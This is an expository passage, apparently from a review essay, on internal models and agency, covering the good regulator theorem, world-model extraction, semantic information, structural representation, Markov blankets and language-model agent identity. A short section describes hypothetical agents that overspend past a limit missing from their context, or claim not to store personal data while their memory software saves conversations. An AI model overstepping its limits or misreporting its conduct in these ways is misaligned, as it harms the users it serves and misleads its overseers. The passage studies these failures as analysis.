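| High | Beach | High | Low |
| Low | Seabed | Low | High |

The rock's location and the state of its clock together determine the height of the current wave. We can group "on the beach at an even time" with "on the seabed at an odd time", and put the remaining combinations in a second group. The first group corresponds to high waves and the second to low ones. The rock, when described by these groups, changes state in step with the sea even though no wave after the first has touched it, so it meets the principle's criteria for a model of the waves.

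The construction depends on knowing the answers before sorting the rock's states. The clock's even and odd states may differ only in when they occur, and there are infinitely many of them, so nobody could list them all. A person who counted the ticks could predict the waves, but the person would have to supply the rule about odd and even numbers.

### Predictions that somebody can use

Thobani concludes that correspondences are easy to find and that a real model must meet two further conditions. Its variables must serve as predictions about the target, and a user, such as a controller or a person, must be able to exploit the mapping between them to succeed at a task. The spring and the rock both have a mapping, but there is no user to exploit it.

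By this standard, whether something is a model depends partly on who uses it. The robot arm's plan could be a model for an engineer who loads it onto a laptop to check for collisions, but not for the arm, which never reads it. Thobani's requirement is therefore close to what a system needs to use a model, not just have one. One way to check whether a system meets it is to scramble the correspondence and see whether the system does worse.

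If only agents could use models, we would have to identify an agent before we could say that something uses a model, so we could not use models to explain what makes something an agent. Thobani avoids this circularity by letting a simple controller count as the user. But then some users of models, such as a missile that navigates by GPS, may not be agents.

Thobani also considers whether a model must be able to run offline, without input from its target. In fog, a ship's crew can still use a chart to predict their position from the ship's speed and heading, whereas the spring has no information about the next stretch of ground. Many people who believe that animals need internal models have this ability in mind, because it lets an animal consider the consequences of an action before taking it. He thinks that requiring complete independence from the target is probably too strict and that partial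 independence may be enough. Even the controllers in the internal model principle receive a correction when they drift off course.

### Models that belong partly to the observer

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the standard for having a model low but make it depend on an observer. In their definition, a system has a model if an observer can consistently treat it as having beliefs about its environment. They conclude that this is possible whenever the system regulates anything at all.

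A simple thermostat shows how the theorem works. Its state is either on or off. Each minute the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then senses whether the temperature is low (19 degrees or less), middling (20) or high (21 or more). It switches on if the temperature is low, switches off if it is high, and otherwise stays as it is.

The good set, G, contains the combinations of thermostat and room that count as success. Suppose these are all the combinations in which the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. Success now does not guarantee success later: if the room is at 21 and the heater is on, the next temperature is 22. A regulating set, which we can call K, is a non-empty part of G that the system never leaves once it is inside. Here K is a loop of four combinations:

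(on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (on, 19)

The observer can now attribute beliefs and goals. For each thermostat state x, the belief map ψ gives the room temperatures y that are compatible with x inside K. The normative map φ gives the temperatures compatible with x inside G:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in K}  
φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}

| Thermostat's state | Temperatures it "believes" possible | Temperatures it "wants" |
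|---|---|---|
| On | 19 or 20 | 19, 20 or 21 |
| Off | 20 or 21 | 19, 20 or 21 |

These beliefs have to change sensibly as new information arrives. Suppose the thermostat is on and then senses a middling temperature. A perfect reasoner who had started with "19 or 20" would conclude that the room had been at 19 and was now at exactly 20. The thermostat stays on, so the observer still attributes "19 or 20" to it. Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget in this way. Its beliefs may be vaguer than the evidence supports, but they must never exclude a state that the evidence leaves open. For an action a and a sensor reading s that take the system from state x to state x′, the condition is:

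update(ψ(x), a, s) ⊆ ψ(x′)

The left side is what the perfect reasoner would conclude, and ⊆ means that the set on the right must contain all of it.

Virgo and colleagues prove an equivalence. K is a regulating set inside G if and only if three things are true of the beliefs and goals that the observer reads off from K and G:

- The beliefs always update consistently.
- In every state, everything the system believes possible is something it wants: ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x).
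- At least one state comes with a non-empty set of beliefs.

The proof mostly restates definitions. If the system never leaves K, then whenever ψ allows the current temperature for the current state, it also allows the next temperature for the next state, which is exactly what consistent updating requires. The other two conditions restate that K lies inside G and that K is not empty.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state. The observer can therefore attribute only one belief to it, that the surroundings are in some condition in which the door will stay open. This belief remains true whatever happens next, so it never needs revising. The observer's description of the surroundings might include draughts, children and the weight of the door, but none of this detail depends on anything in the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues call the model trivial and doubt that it is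 worth taking seriously.

A detective is a regulator with a rich model. Each interview or clue changes the detective's state, and with it the list of suspects, which affects what the detective does next. Virgo and colleagues describe the detective as highly "intertwined" with the environment. The thermostat, which has two beliefs, is barely more intertwined than the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues do not offer a measure of intertwinement, so the theorem leaves open how rich a model has to be before we can infer anything about the system from it.

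An observer has to draw the line between the system and its environment, decide what the system is trying to do, and choose a regulating set before any of these beliefs exist. The thermostat has only one possible K, but a more complicated system may have many, each giving it different beliefs. The attributed model does not have to describe the environment the system is actually in. The model therefore depends partly on the observer's choices, but it also depends on the system, because the dynamics limit which interpretations work. If somebody reversed the thermostat's wiring so that it switched on when the room was hot, no regulating set would exist inside G.

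The good set can also concern the system's own condition, such as an animal's body temperature. The theorem then applies to systems that regulate themselves, but the resulting beliefs are still about the environment. They form a self-model only to the extent that the observer counts facts about the system, such as its location, as part of the environment.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) aim to express Dennett's intentional stance mathematically. They prove that every system has at least one interpretation as an agent with beliefs and a goal, though it may be trivial. Merely having an as-if model of this kind therefore doesn't distinguish agents from other systems.

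*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system together with an interpretation of it. Under this interpretation, the system updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem and chooses the best action given those beliefs. The beliefs must be consistent, but they can be wrong about the world. Even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as influencing hidden states of the world. The 2009 account of agency, by contrast, needs no interpreter.

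### The Watt governor

James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, has long served as a test case for theories of representation. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two metal balls on hinged arms. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. If the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) recounts how the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of control without representations. A computer might control the engine by measuring its speed, comparing it with a target and calculating a new valve setting, but the governor uses only forces.

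Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, show that active inference can describe the governor anyway. They begin by treating the angle of the arms, θ, as the governor's observation, and write down a generative model for it:

θ = h + noise  
dh/dt = −α(h − θ₀) + noise

Here h is a hidden state of the engine, as the governor supposedly sees it, and θ₀ is the angle at which the engine runs steadily. The number α sets how fast the hidden state is supposed to return to θ₀. Baltieri and colleagues then work out how a system with this model would act to reduce its prediction errors. They make α very large, so that the governor in effect always expects the angle θ₀. Finally, they choose values for the remaining constants, including how precise the observations are. The equation for the governor's action becomes:

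da/dt = −sin(θ₀) (k / I) (θ − θ₀)

In this equation, k relates the height of the balls to the engine's torque, and I is the flywheel's moment of inertia. The right-hand side is exactly what ordinary mechanics gives for the engine's acceleration near its steady speed. The same motion therefore has two descriptions, one that uses beliefs and predictions and one that uses only forces.

Baltieri and colleagues say it would be a "category mistake" to look for the generative model inside the governor. The noise terms stand for an observer's uncertainty, and the observer made α large to get the equations to match. They also note that we could reverse the roles and treat the engine as an agent that controls what it observes of the governor. If either part can be the agent under the equations, we cannot use them to tell which one is. Baltieri and colleagues suggest that a more principled answer might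 come from Barandiaran and colleagues' interactional asymmetry, the condition about which side changes the terms of the interaction, but they leave this for later work.

Some systems may still contain generative models. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes between being a model and having one. The governor is a model of its environment from an observer's point of view. A brain that uses a generative model to reduce prediction errors would have a model, and might also use it to imagine things that are not happening. The suggested test is whether assuming that a system has a model leads to predictions we would not otherwise have made. The governor fails this test because the mechanical equations already predict everything it does.

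### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

So far, the observer has supplied most of the content of the as-if models. To attribute beliefs to the doorstop, someone first has to know how the door and its surroundings behave. Richens and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, shows that a person who does not know how the environment behaves can find out by questioning the agent.

The recovered model consists of estimates of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Besides the conditions on the environment already described, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it has at least two actions available, and that it does not choose at random. Its competence has two parameters. The depth n is the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent:

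P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

This must hold for every goal up to depth n. The error in the recovered model then has a limit:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate. For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 50 and about 0.02 at depth 1,000. Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it meets the condition for long enough goals. The agent may still know little about rare events, because the error can be large compared with their small probability.

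To see how the extraction works, suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. We offer the robot a choice between two goals, each with a different first move, so that its first action shows which one it has picked:

- Push the door ten times, with the door opening at most r times.
- Push the door ten times, with the door opening more than r times.

We then repeat the question with different values of r. If the door opens 70 percent of the time, an optimal robot picks "more than r" when r is 6 or less, and "at most r" when r is 7 or more. The switch comes at the median number of successes, so we can infer that the probability is near 0.7. More pushes give a sharper estimate. A robot with some failure rate may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate but still useful. We recover the whole model by repeating this for every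 state, action and result.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, has since extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and environments they can only partly see. For random choices in a fully visible environment, the proof requires δ below one half and gives a looser limit on the error. A competent agent therefore cannot avoid encoding how its environment works by randomising. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than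 the original theorem required.

This is much stronger than an as-if attribution. Richens and colleagues point out that under some older theorems, which let us attribute beliefs and preferences to anyone who chooses consistently, we can fit a world model even to a system that acts completely at random. Such a system carries no information about its environment, so questioning it would reveal nothing. An agent that passes their test must carry real information about the effects of its actions, because it could not succeed at so many goals otherwise. That information may still be spread across its choices instead of stored in a separate part. For example, an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would pass, but the questioner would have to derive the predictions from its entries.

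The argument goes from agency to a model because competence at many goals is one of its assumptions. Richens and colleagues compare the result with two familiar problems. In planning, we work out how to act from a model and a goal. In inverse reinforcement learning, we work out the goal from a model and a record of behaviour. Their theorem recovers the model from the goals and the behaviour. A model is only one of these three things, so on its own it does not determine how a system will act, or whether it acts at all. Of two robots with the same accurate model of the sticky door, one could open it and the other could keep it shut.

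## When a system uses the model it has

Thobani argues that a correspondence is a model only if a user can exploit it, so we need a way to tell whether anything does. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a test for any physical system. They scramble the correlation between the system and its environment, leave everything else alone, and measure how much this changes the system's viability.

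### Scrambling the correlation

Kolchinsky and Wolpert introduce the test with three thought experiments. If we swapped rocks between fields, a year later they would be about as intact as if we had left them alone. A hurricane needs a continual flow of energy from warm ocean to cool air, but it does not need information about its surroundings. If we moved it to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air, it would be in much the same state an hour later. By contrast, birds that have hidden food around a forest rely on their memory of the hiding places. If we put each bird in a random forest, it could not find its food and would be more likely to die within the year.

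The birds keep their memories when we move them, but the memories no longer match the forest. Mutual information measures this kind of match. It is the amount, in bits, that the state of one thing tells us about the state of another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

X is the state of the system at the start (what the bird remembers), Y is the state of the environment (where the food is), and p(x, y) is the probability of finding the two together. Scrambling replaces p(x, y) with p(x) p(y), the probability if X and Y were independent. Each memory is still as common as before, each arrangement of food is too, and birds and forests go on changing by the same rules. Only the mutual information has gone, so any later difference in viability must come from losing it. That difference is the viability value of the information:

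ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

V is the system's viability at the end of a chosen period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert normally use negative entropy for V, so V is higher when the system's possible states are less scattered. They use it because very few arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so a system that could be in any of many arrangements is unlikely to be alive. But low entropy does not guarantee survival, and they offer an alternative measure, the probability that the system is in one of its viable states. For an animal, this is the probability that it survives.

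### Three foragers with the same memory

Suppose food is at A or B with equal chance, and a forager has time to visit only one. It survives if it finds the food and dies if it doesn't. Three foragers each store the food's location perfectly, which is one bit of mutual information. The first goes to the stored location, the second always goes to A, and the third goes to the location it didn't store.

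After scrambling, the memory is right half the time, whatever the food's location, and every forager has an even chance of finding the food.

| Forager | Information stored | Survival | Survival after scrambling | Viability value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the stored location | 1 bit | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Always goes to A | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Goes to the other location | 1 bit | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

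Someone who examined only the memories would find no difference between these foragers. The one that always goes to A doesn't use its memory, just as the robot arm doesn't use its unread plan. The one that goes to the wrong place depends on its memory as much as the successful forager does, but it would live longer if the memory were unreliable. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it.

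This comparison depends on how we measure viability. If we used negative entropy and counted "alive" and "dead" as one state each, the forager that goes the wrong way would score as well as the successful one, because certain death is as predictable as certain survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid this in their own simulation by treating death as a condition with very high entropy.

### How many of the bits matter

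Scrambling all the information at once shows whether any of it matters, but not which part. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that has one bit about the location of its food and 1,000 bits about things that never affect its survival. To find the bit that matters, they scramble only part of the information by grouping states of the environment so that the system can no longer tell the states in a group apart.

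The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information that such a grouping can leave while keeping viability exactly the same. Semantic efficiency is the share of the original information that this represents:

semantic efficiency = semantic information / I(X; Y)

For the system with 1,001 bits, the semantic information is one bit and the efficiency is about 0.1 percent.

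A simulated agent gives a less extreme case. It starts in the middle of a row of five locations, with food equally likely to be at any of them. It knows exactly where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information. But the agent can eat food one location away, so it can eat at once if the food is at location 2, 3 or 4. It only needs to know whether the food is at the far left, at the far right or within reach. With probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, that takes about 1.37 bits, for an efficiency of roughly 0.6.

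Semantic information includes harmful bits. The wrong-way forager therefore has one bit of semantic information and an efficiency of 100 percent, the same as the successful forager, while the forager that always goes to A has no semantic information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest defining agency by semantic information, so that a system with more of it is more of an autonomous agent, but they leave open which of their measures to use. The wrong-way forager is as much an agent as the successful one if we count bits, but it ranks below a rock if we use viability value, because its information harms it.

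### A forager with a noisy sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the test to a simulated forager. The forager moves across a square at constant speed, burning fuel. Food appears at random places and decays. The forager detects food up to four units away, turns towards it, and collects any that comes within one unit. Its viability is its expected lifetime.

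Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the information by adding an error to the direction in which the forager turned. At noise level η, the error is anywhere up to η × 180 degrees to either side, and each detection carries log₂(1/η) bits about the direction of the food. They simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels.

As the noise increased, the average lifetime at first hardly changed, and then it fell sharply. The position of the drop follows from geometry. The forager sweeps up everything within one unit of its path, so it can still reach food four units away if its heading is off by no more than about 14.5 degrees. With r for the collecting distance and R for the sensing distance, the critical noise level is:

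η_c = (1/π) sin⁻¹(r/R) ≈ 0.08

This threshold corresponds to about 3.6 bits per detection. A more precise sensor slightly shortens the forager's path to food it would have reached anyway, while a less precise one sometimes causes it to miss the food. Each extra bit extends the forager's lifetime most near this threshold. The threshold stayed the same when Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed or had it search differently, such as by wandering at random, because the formula contains only the two distances.

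A forager that turns in a random direction still runs into some food. At the speed used for the main results, its expected lifetime was about 0.83 times as long as a full tank lasts, compared with 0.5 if it had found no food, because it started with half a tank. If food is plentiful enough for its speed, even this forager can replace fuel as fast as it burns it and survive almost indefinitely. Information from the sensor would then no longer make a difference to survival, even though the sensor and the steering rule would be unchanged.

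Sowinski and colleagues suggest that such thresholds might help explain how agents arise. That is speculative, since the programmers had already given this forager a rule for steering towards food. The result is better evidence about how precise a system's information must be to be useful. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, review similar thresholds in other models, including a simulated planet whose living things help regulate its conditions. They also discuss proposals to study semantic information in synthetic cells.

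### Choices behind the measurement

A system's score can change with the period over which it is measured. Scrambling a bird's memories would not affect its survival over one minute, or over two centuries, by which time it would be dead anyway. For human beings, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest periods between about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, and 100 years.

The viability value also depends on the starting distribution. Suppose the food in the earlier example is at A 90 percent of the time. The successful forager still always survives, but after scrambling, its memory is right 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so the viability value drops from 0.5 to 0.18. The value drops even though the forager has not changed, because the food's location is now easier to guess.

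The researcher also has to choose where the system ends and what counts as viability. Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as coming from the system itself, unlike a goal that an outsider assigns. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function, though it may be possible in principle to derive one from the system's dynamics. To find agents automatically, they also propose searching for the system, period and starting distribution that give the highest score, but they leave this for later work.

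A positive score does not mean the system has a self-model. The bird's memories are about the forest rather than about itself, and a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient can get a positive score without any map. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say their framework avoids the question of what internal models a system has, if any. To test whether a system uses a self-model, we would have to scramble the correspondence between one part of the system and another, for example by giving each robot arm the plan of a different arm. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention measuring information between a system's parts as a possible extension, but do not develop it.

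The score also does not show whether the system acts as a single agent. We could treat ten food-caching birds as a single system and measure its viability by how many are alive after a year. Scrambling their memories would lower that number even if each bird looked only for its own food and ignored the others.

### Exploitable and exploited correspondence

Philosophers of mind distinguish between a correspondence that a system could exploit and one that it does exploit. The correspondence they usually have in mind is structural, as on an underground map. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Shea:

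V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

The v's are parts of the map, such as dots, and f matches each dot to a station. V is a relation between dots, such as being joined by a line, and H is a relation between stations, such as being one stop apart. The formula means that two dots are joined exactly when their stations are one stop apart. Such correspondences are easy to find, so philosophers who base representation on them also require the system to use the correspondence to do something.

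In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) give a causal account of exploitation, in which a system exploits the similarity between a map and its target if changing that similarity would change how well the system performs. Their example is a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain with "place cells" that each fire when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for nearby locations tend to fire together. They imagine distorting this pattern after a rat has learned a maze. If the rat exploits the correspondence between the pattern and the maze, it should become worse at finding food, and a larger distortion should do more damage.

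Someone might object that the map's structure explains everything the rat does, so the similarity has no work of its own. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that we need to distinguish what the rat does from whether it succeeds. The same change to the map can help in one maze and harm in another. Their argument implies the following results:

| What we change | Rat's route | Rat's success |
|---|---|---|
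| Nothing | Usual route | High |
| The map | New route | Lower |
| The maze | Usual route | Lower |
| Both, so that they still match | New route | High |

The map determines the route, but success depends on whether the map matches the maze. The scrambling test relies on this too. It keeps all the memories and all the forests, and changes only which memory is paired with which forest.

Success here can mean success at any function, such as finding food or planning a movement, so this account also covers systems whose survival is not at stake. The Columbia arm uses its self-model in this sense, though it might score zero on a strict viability test, since missing a ball does not damage it. (A closer match does not always help, either. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski note that an extremely detailed map can cost more to build and use than it is worth.)

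We still need to say what the system exploits. Bats hunt with ultrasound, and some crickets can hear it. Artiga considers a cell in a cricket's ear that is on when there is ultrasound and off when there isn't. We can find a structural correspondence even here, since the cell fires much faster when on than when off, and ultrasound has a much higher frequency than ordinary noise. The cricket escapes bats because the cell's states match what is happening outside. If we scrambled that match, bats would presumably catch more crickets.

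But the cricket uses only the individual states, not the relation between "on" and "off", whereas someone travelling from Paris to Berlin with a map uses the distances between the dots. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski make a similar point about a thermostat with a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes. The strip's shape at 33 degrees is normally close to its shape at 34, but the thermostat would work just as well if it were closer to the shape at 17, as long as each shape switched the heating correctly. Artiga concludes that "using a structure" is too easy a requirement to meet if it includes cases like the cricket's. Stricter versions exclude these cases, but then the extra conditions may provide most of the explanation.

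Recordings from the brain may not settle which kind of use is going on. In a reply to critics, Shea (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, discusses three ways that a rat might use its place cells, which the philosopher Elisabeth Camp had distinguished:

1. The rat keeps a list of pairs of locations that it has travelled between. Cells firing together may have helped it compile the list, but it plans from the list alone.
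2. The rat works out routes by running through chains of cells that fire together, and uses the time between firings as a guide to distance.
3. Activity spreads through all the cells at once, so that the whole pattern works as a single map.

Shea accepts that only the second and third exploit the correspondence between cells firing together and places being close, and that much of the evidence he had cited also fits the first. The neuroscientist John Krakauer also argued that there is little evidence that these firing sequences play any part in causing the rat's choice of route. Shea thinks newer evidence from humans suggests that they do, but agrees that it is not conclusive.

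### Recalling an identity and acting on it

An AI system can also have a self-model without using it. A language-model agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which supplies instructions, stores memories, retrieves documents and runs tools. The language model keeps nothing between calls. It can use the agent's name, role, goals and limits only if the software puts them into its context, the text it is processing, or retains them in some other form that affects the next output.

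Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, argue that such an agent can state every fact about its identity correctly and still fail to act on them together. They call each fact an ingredient, and count it as active at a given step if it is present in a way that can affect the model's next output. They then divide the agent's activity into windows of several steps and define two scores:

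- **Weak persistence** is the proportion of windows in which every ingredient is active at some step.
- **Strong persistence** is the proportion of windows in which all the ingredients are active at the same step.

Strong persistence is never higher than weak persistence, but it can be much lower. Suppose a travel-booking agent has its instruction to buy tickets in context only on even-numbered steps, and its £200 spending limit only on odd-numbered steps. Every window of two steps contains both, so weak persistence is 1. The two are never in context together, so strong persistence is 0. If we ask the agent on an odd-numbered step what its limit is, it can answer correctly. If it buys a ticket on the next step, the limit is no longer in its context, and nothing else there rules out spending £900.

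Perrier and Bennett also define measures of how closely the active ingredients match a reference identity, how gradually they change from step to step, how consistently the agent answers repeated questions about itself, and how well it recovers after its identity drifts.

Their results are theorems and constructed examples. One is that retrieving documents can raise weak persistence by bringing back missing ingredients, but can lower strong persistence, because long documents may push part of the identity description out of the context. Another is a limit on what prompting can repair. If five ingredients have drifted and prompts can restore only two, the agent can recover at most 40 percent of what it lost, however well it describes the correction. In one example, an agent says it never stores personal data while its memory software is saving whole conversations to disk.

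Perrier and Bennett ran no experiments, so these results show that the failure is possible, but not how common it is. A high strong persistence score would not rule out the failure either, because the score counts a window as a success if all the ingredients are active together at any step, even if the agent only summarises its progress at that step and buys the ticket at another. We could avoid this by checking only the steps at which the agent acts.

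An ingredient can be in the context and still have no effect on the action. Perrier and Bennett note that models use long contexts unevenly. To find out whether booking agents use their spending limits, we could swap the limits between them, change nothing else and see what they buy. An agent that correctly states its new limit but buys the same tickets as before has the information and is not using it.

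## Whose boundary the model serves

Even when we know that a system uses a model, we still have to ask what the model helps to maintain. A booking agent that uses its spending limit protects its customer's money, but the agent would run just as well if the customer went broke.

### A turbine, a thermostat and a bacterium

Engineers sometimes run a digital twin of a machine, a simulation updated with sensor readings from the real machine. Suppose the twin of a wind turbine predicts that a bearing will fail in March, and an engineer replaces the bearing in February. The model is about the turbine, but it runs on a computer in an office, and the turbine doesn't use it.

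A thermostat acts on its own information about the room, but the people in the house set it to 20 degrees because they like that temperature. The thermostat would last just as long if the house were kept at 15 degrees.

The bacterium *E. coli* uses information for its own upkeep. When its surroundings warm up, it turns down the genes it needs for breathing oxygen before the oxygen runs out. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) uses this as an example of anticipation in a living system. The bacterium's chemistry contains a small model of its surroundings, in which warmth comes before a lack of oxygen. If experimenters reverse that pattern, later generations lose the response.

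The scrambling test is not enough to tell the turbine from the bacterium, so we also have to look at what maintains each one. If someone swapped the twins of two turbines, the engineers would replace the wrong bearings, and both turbines would break down sooner. The twin's information therefore has viability value for the turbine, just as the bacterium's has for the bacterium.

| Model | What acts on it | What suffers if it is wrong | What maintains the system |
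|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twin of a turbine | The engineer | The turbine and its owner | The engineer |
| Thermostat's reading of the room | The thermostat | The people in the house | The people in the house |
| Bacterium's link between warmth and oxygen | The bacterium | The bacterium | The bacterium |

If we loaded the digital twin onto the turbine's controller, the twin would become a self-model, and the turbine could slow its blades to protect a worn bearing. That would be a small act of self-maintenance, but someone else would still have to replace the bearing.

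### Markov blankets

The free energy principle, the theory behind active inference, describes the boundary between a system and its surroundings mathematically. It uses the Markov blanket, a concept the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for reasoning about probabilities. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, explain Pearl's concept with a burglar alarm.

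The alarm goes off when something moves in the house, which could be a burglar or the neighbour's cat. A surge in the electricity supply can also set it off. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have promised to phone the owner if they hear it, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. To find the Markov blanket of "movement", we collect three kinds of variable:

1. its direct causes, which are the burglar and the cat;
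2. its direct effects, which here means the alarm;
3. any other direct causes of those effects, which here means the surge.

Once we know about all four, the phone calls tell us nothing more about whether anything moved. The surge has to be in the blanket because it competes with movement as an explanation. If the alarm went off and there was no surge, movement becomes more likely. With x for the movement, y for the phone calls and b for the blanket:

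p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) p(y | b)

This Markov blanket is a list of the facts we need to estimate one variable. The items on it, a cat, a burglar, an alarm and a power surge, do not form the boundary of anything.

Friston and others apply the same condition to physical systems. For a bacterium, the account runs like this:

1. Divide all the states into internal ones (the chemistry inside), external ones (the surroundings) and blanket states between them.
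2. Divide the blanket into sensory states, such as the receptors on the membrane, and active states, such as the tails that the bacterium swims with. External states do not directly affect the active states, and internal states do not directly affect the sensory ones.
3. Require that the internal and external states are independent of each other once we know the blanket.
4. The inside and the outside can still be correlated, because both vary with the blanket. An observer can therefore match each average internal state with a set of probabilities for the external states, and treat the inside as an estimate of the outside.
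5. Assume that the system keeps returning to its characteristic states. Its internal and active states will then tend to change as if they were reducing a quantity called free energy.

With η for the external states, s for what the system senses and q for the estimate that the observer reads off from the inside, free energy is:

F = D( q(η) ‖ p(η | s) ) − ln p(s)

D measures how far the estimate is from the best one possible given s, and it is never negative. The second term is surprise, in the technical sense used in active inference. Free energy can therefore fall if the estimate improves, or if the system acts so that it senses something less surprising, as when a bacterium swims out of water that is too salty. Staying within its usual states also keeps the bacterium intact, so on this account the model serves the boundary.

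But the derivation assumes a system with a lasting boundary and shows how to describe it. It does not explain how the boundary lasts. The mathematics also works if we swap the system and its surroundings, as with the Watt governor and its engine. We could even try to draw a Markov blanket around a stone.

### A boundary in the model or in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature on free energy mixes up two uses of Markov blankets. A "Pearl blanket" is a tool for inference, as in the alarm example. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. In a preprint of the paper, they say Pearl blankets belong to the map and Friston blankets to the territory.

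Bruineberg and colleagues connect this with two research programmes. In "inference with a model", scientists describe a system using a model that contains blankets, without having to suppose that the blankets exist outside the model. In "inference within a model", the system itself is the model, and a blanket physically marks its edge. They think only the second programme could show where an organism or a mind ends, and only with extra philosophical premises. Any conclusion about that boundary would then depend on those premises, which the success of Markov blankets in statistics would not support.

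*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) points out a technical difficulty. People usually picture a blanket in terms of what physically affects what, as with a cell wall, but the definition concerns only statistical independence, and the two do not always coincide. If a porter at a gate gives the same news to the people inside and outside in the morning and has forgotten it by evening, the porter's state in the evening does not explain why both groups know the same thing, even though all the news went through the porter. In the same way, a membrane can stand between a cell's inside and outside without its present state making them independent. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions the inference from sparse physical connections to a blanket, using two standard models of systems that, like living things,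 are out of equilibrium.

Defenders of the theory have answered both objections. On the technical one, *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) says that several problems go away if we define blankets over whole histories instead of momentary states. A record of the porter's entire day would explain why the two groups know the same news. Another option is to relax the definition, and *One person's modus ponens* (2022) describes "soft blankets", which let some influence through, and a "blanket index" that is zero when none gets through.

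Ramstead (2021) replies to the philosophical objection in *The empire strikes back*, arguing that Pearl blankets and Friston blankets are the same mathematical object in different settings. He compares them to the number 1, which has no natural numbers between it and 2 but infinitely many real numbers. He seems right about the mathematics, but Bruineberg and colleagues could accept this and still ask what justifies identifying the object with a cell's edge.

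Ramstead's other reply is that the free energy principle is a piece of physics, and that we can treat its models as useful fictions. Scientists using it build models of an organism's boundary and improve them by checking how well they fit the evidence. This is a reasonable way to do science, but it gives up the claim that matters here. If a blanket is a useful fiction, finding one does not show that the organism maintains it. (*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* places the readings on a continuum from useful tool to real boundary. *There is no “inference within a model”* is more sceptical than Bruineberg and colleagues, and argues that neither kind of blanket can settle whether the mind extends beyond the body.)

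We could test whether a system maintains its own boundary by damaging the boundary and seeing whether the system repairs it. A living cell can often reseal a small hole in its membrane, whereas a scratch on a stone remains. We could not have predicted this difference just by drawing a Markov blanket around each of them.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel and colleagues argue that who draws the boundary affects every part of agency. They divide the 2009 conditions into four and claim that we cannot check any of the four without first making a choice. They call a full set of such choices a reference frame.

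Someone has to decide where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. The stick could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. With a learning program, we could draw the boundary around the whole neural network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers. This choice can change, for example, the program's best possible policy.

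An agent is the source of its own actions, like a bird flapping its wings and unlike a wall that falls because a wrecking ball hits it. Kenton and colleagues developed a way to find agents in a diagram of causes and effects, but the result depends on which variables the diagram includes. Abel and colleagues conclude that the same system can count as an agent under one choice of variables and not under another.

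A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of outputting 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. In the mathematics of learning from rewards, any behaviour is consistent with a reward that is always zero, because every action earns the same reward. To rule out silly goals, we need a further principle, such as preferring goals that are simple or that help us predict the system.

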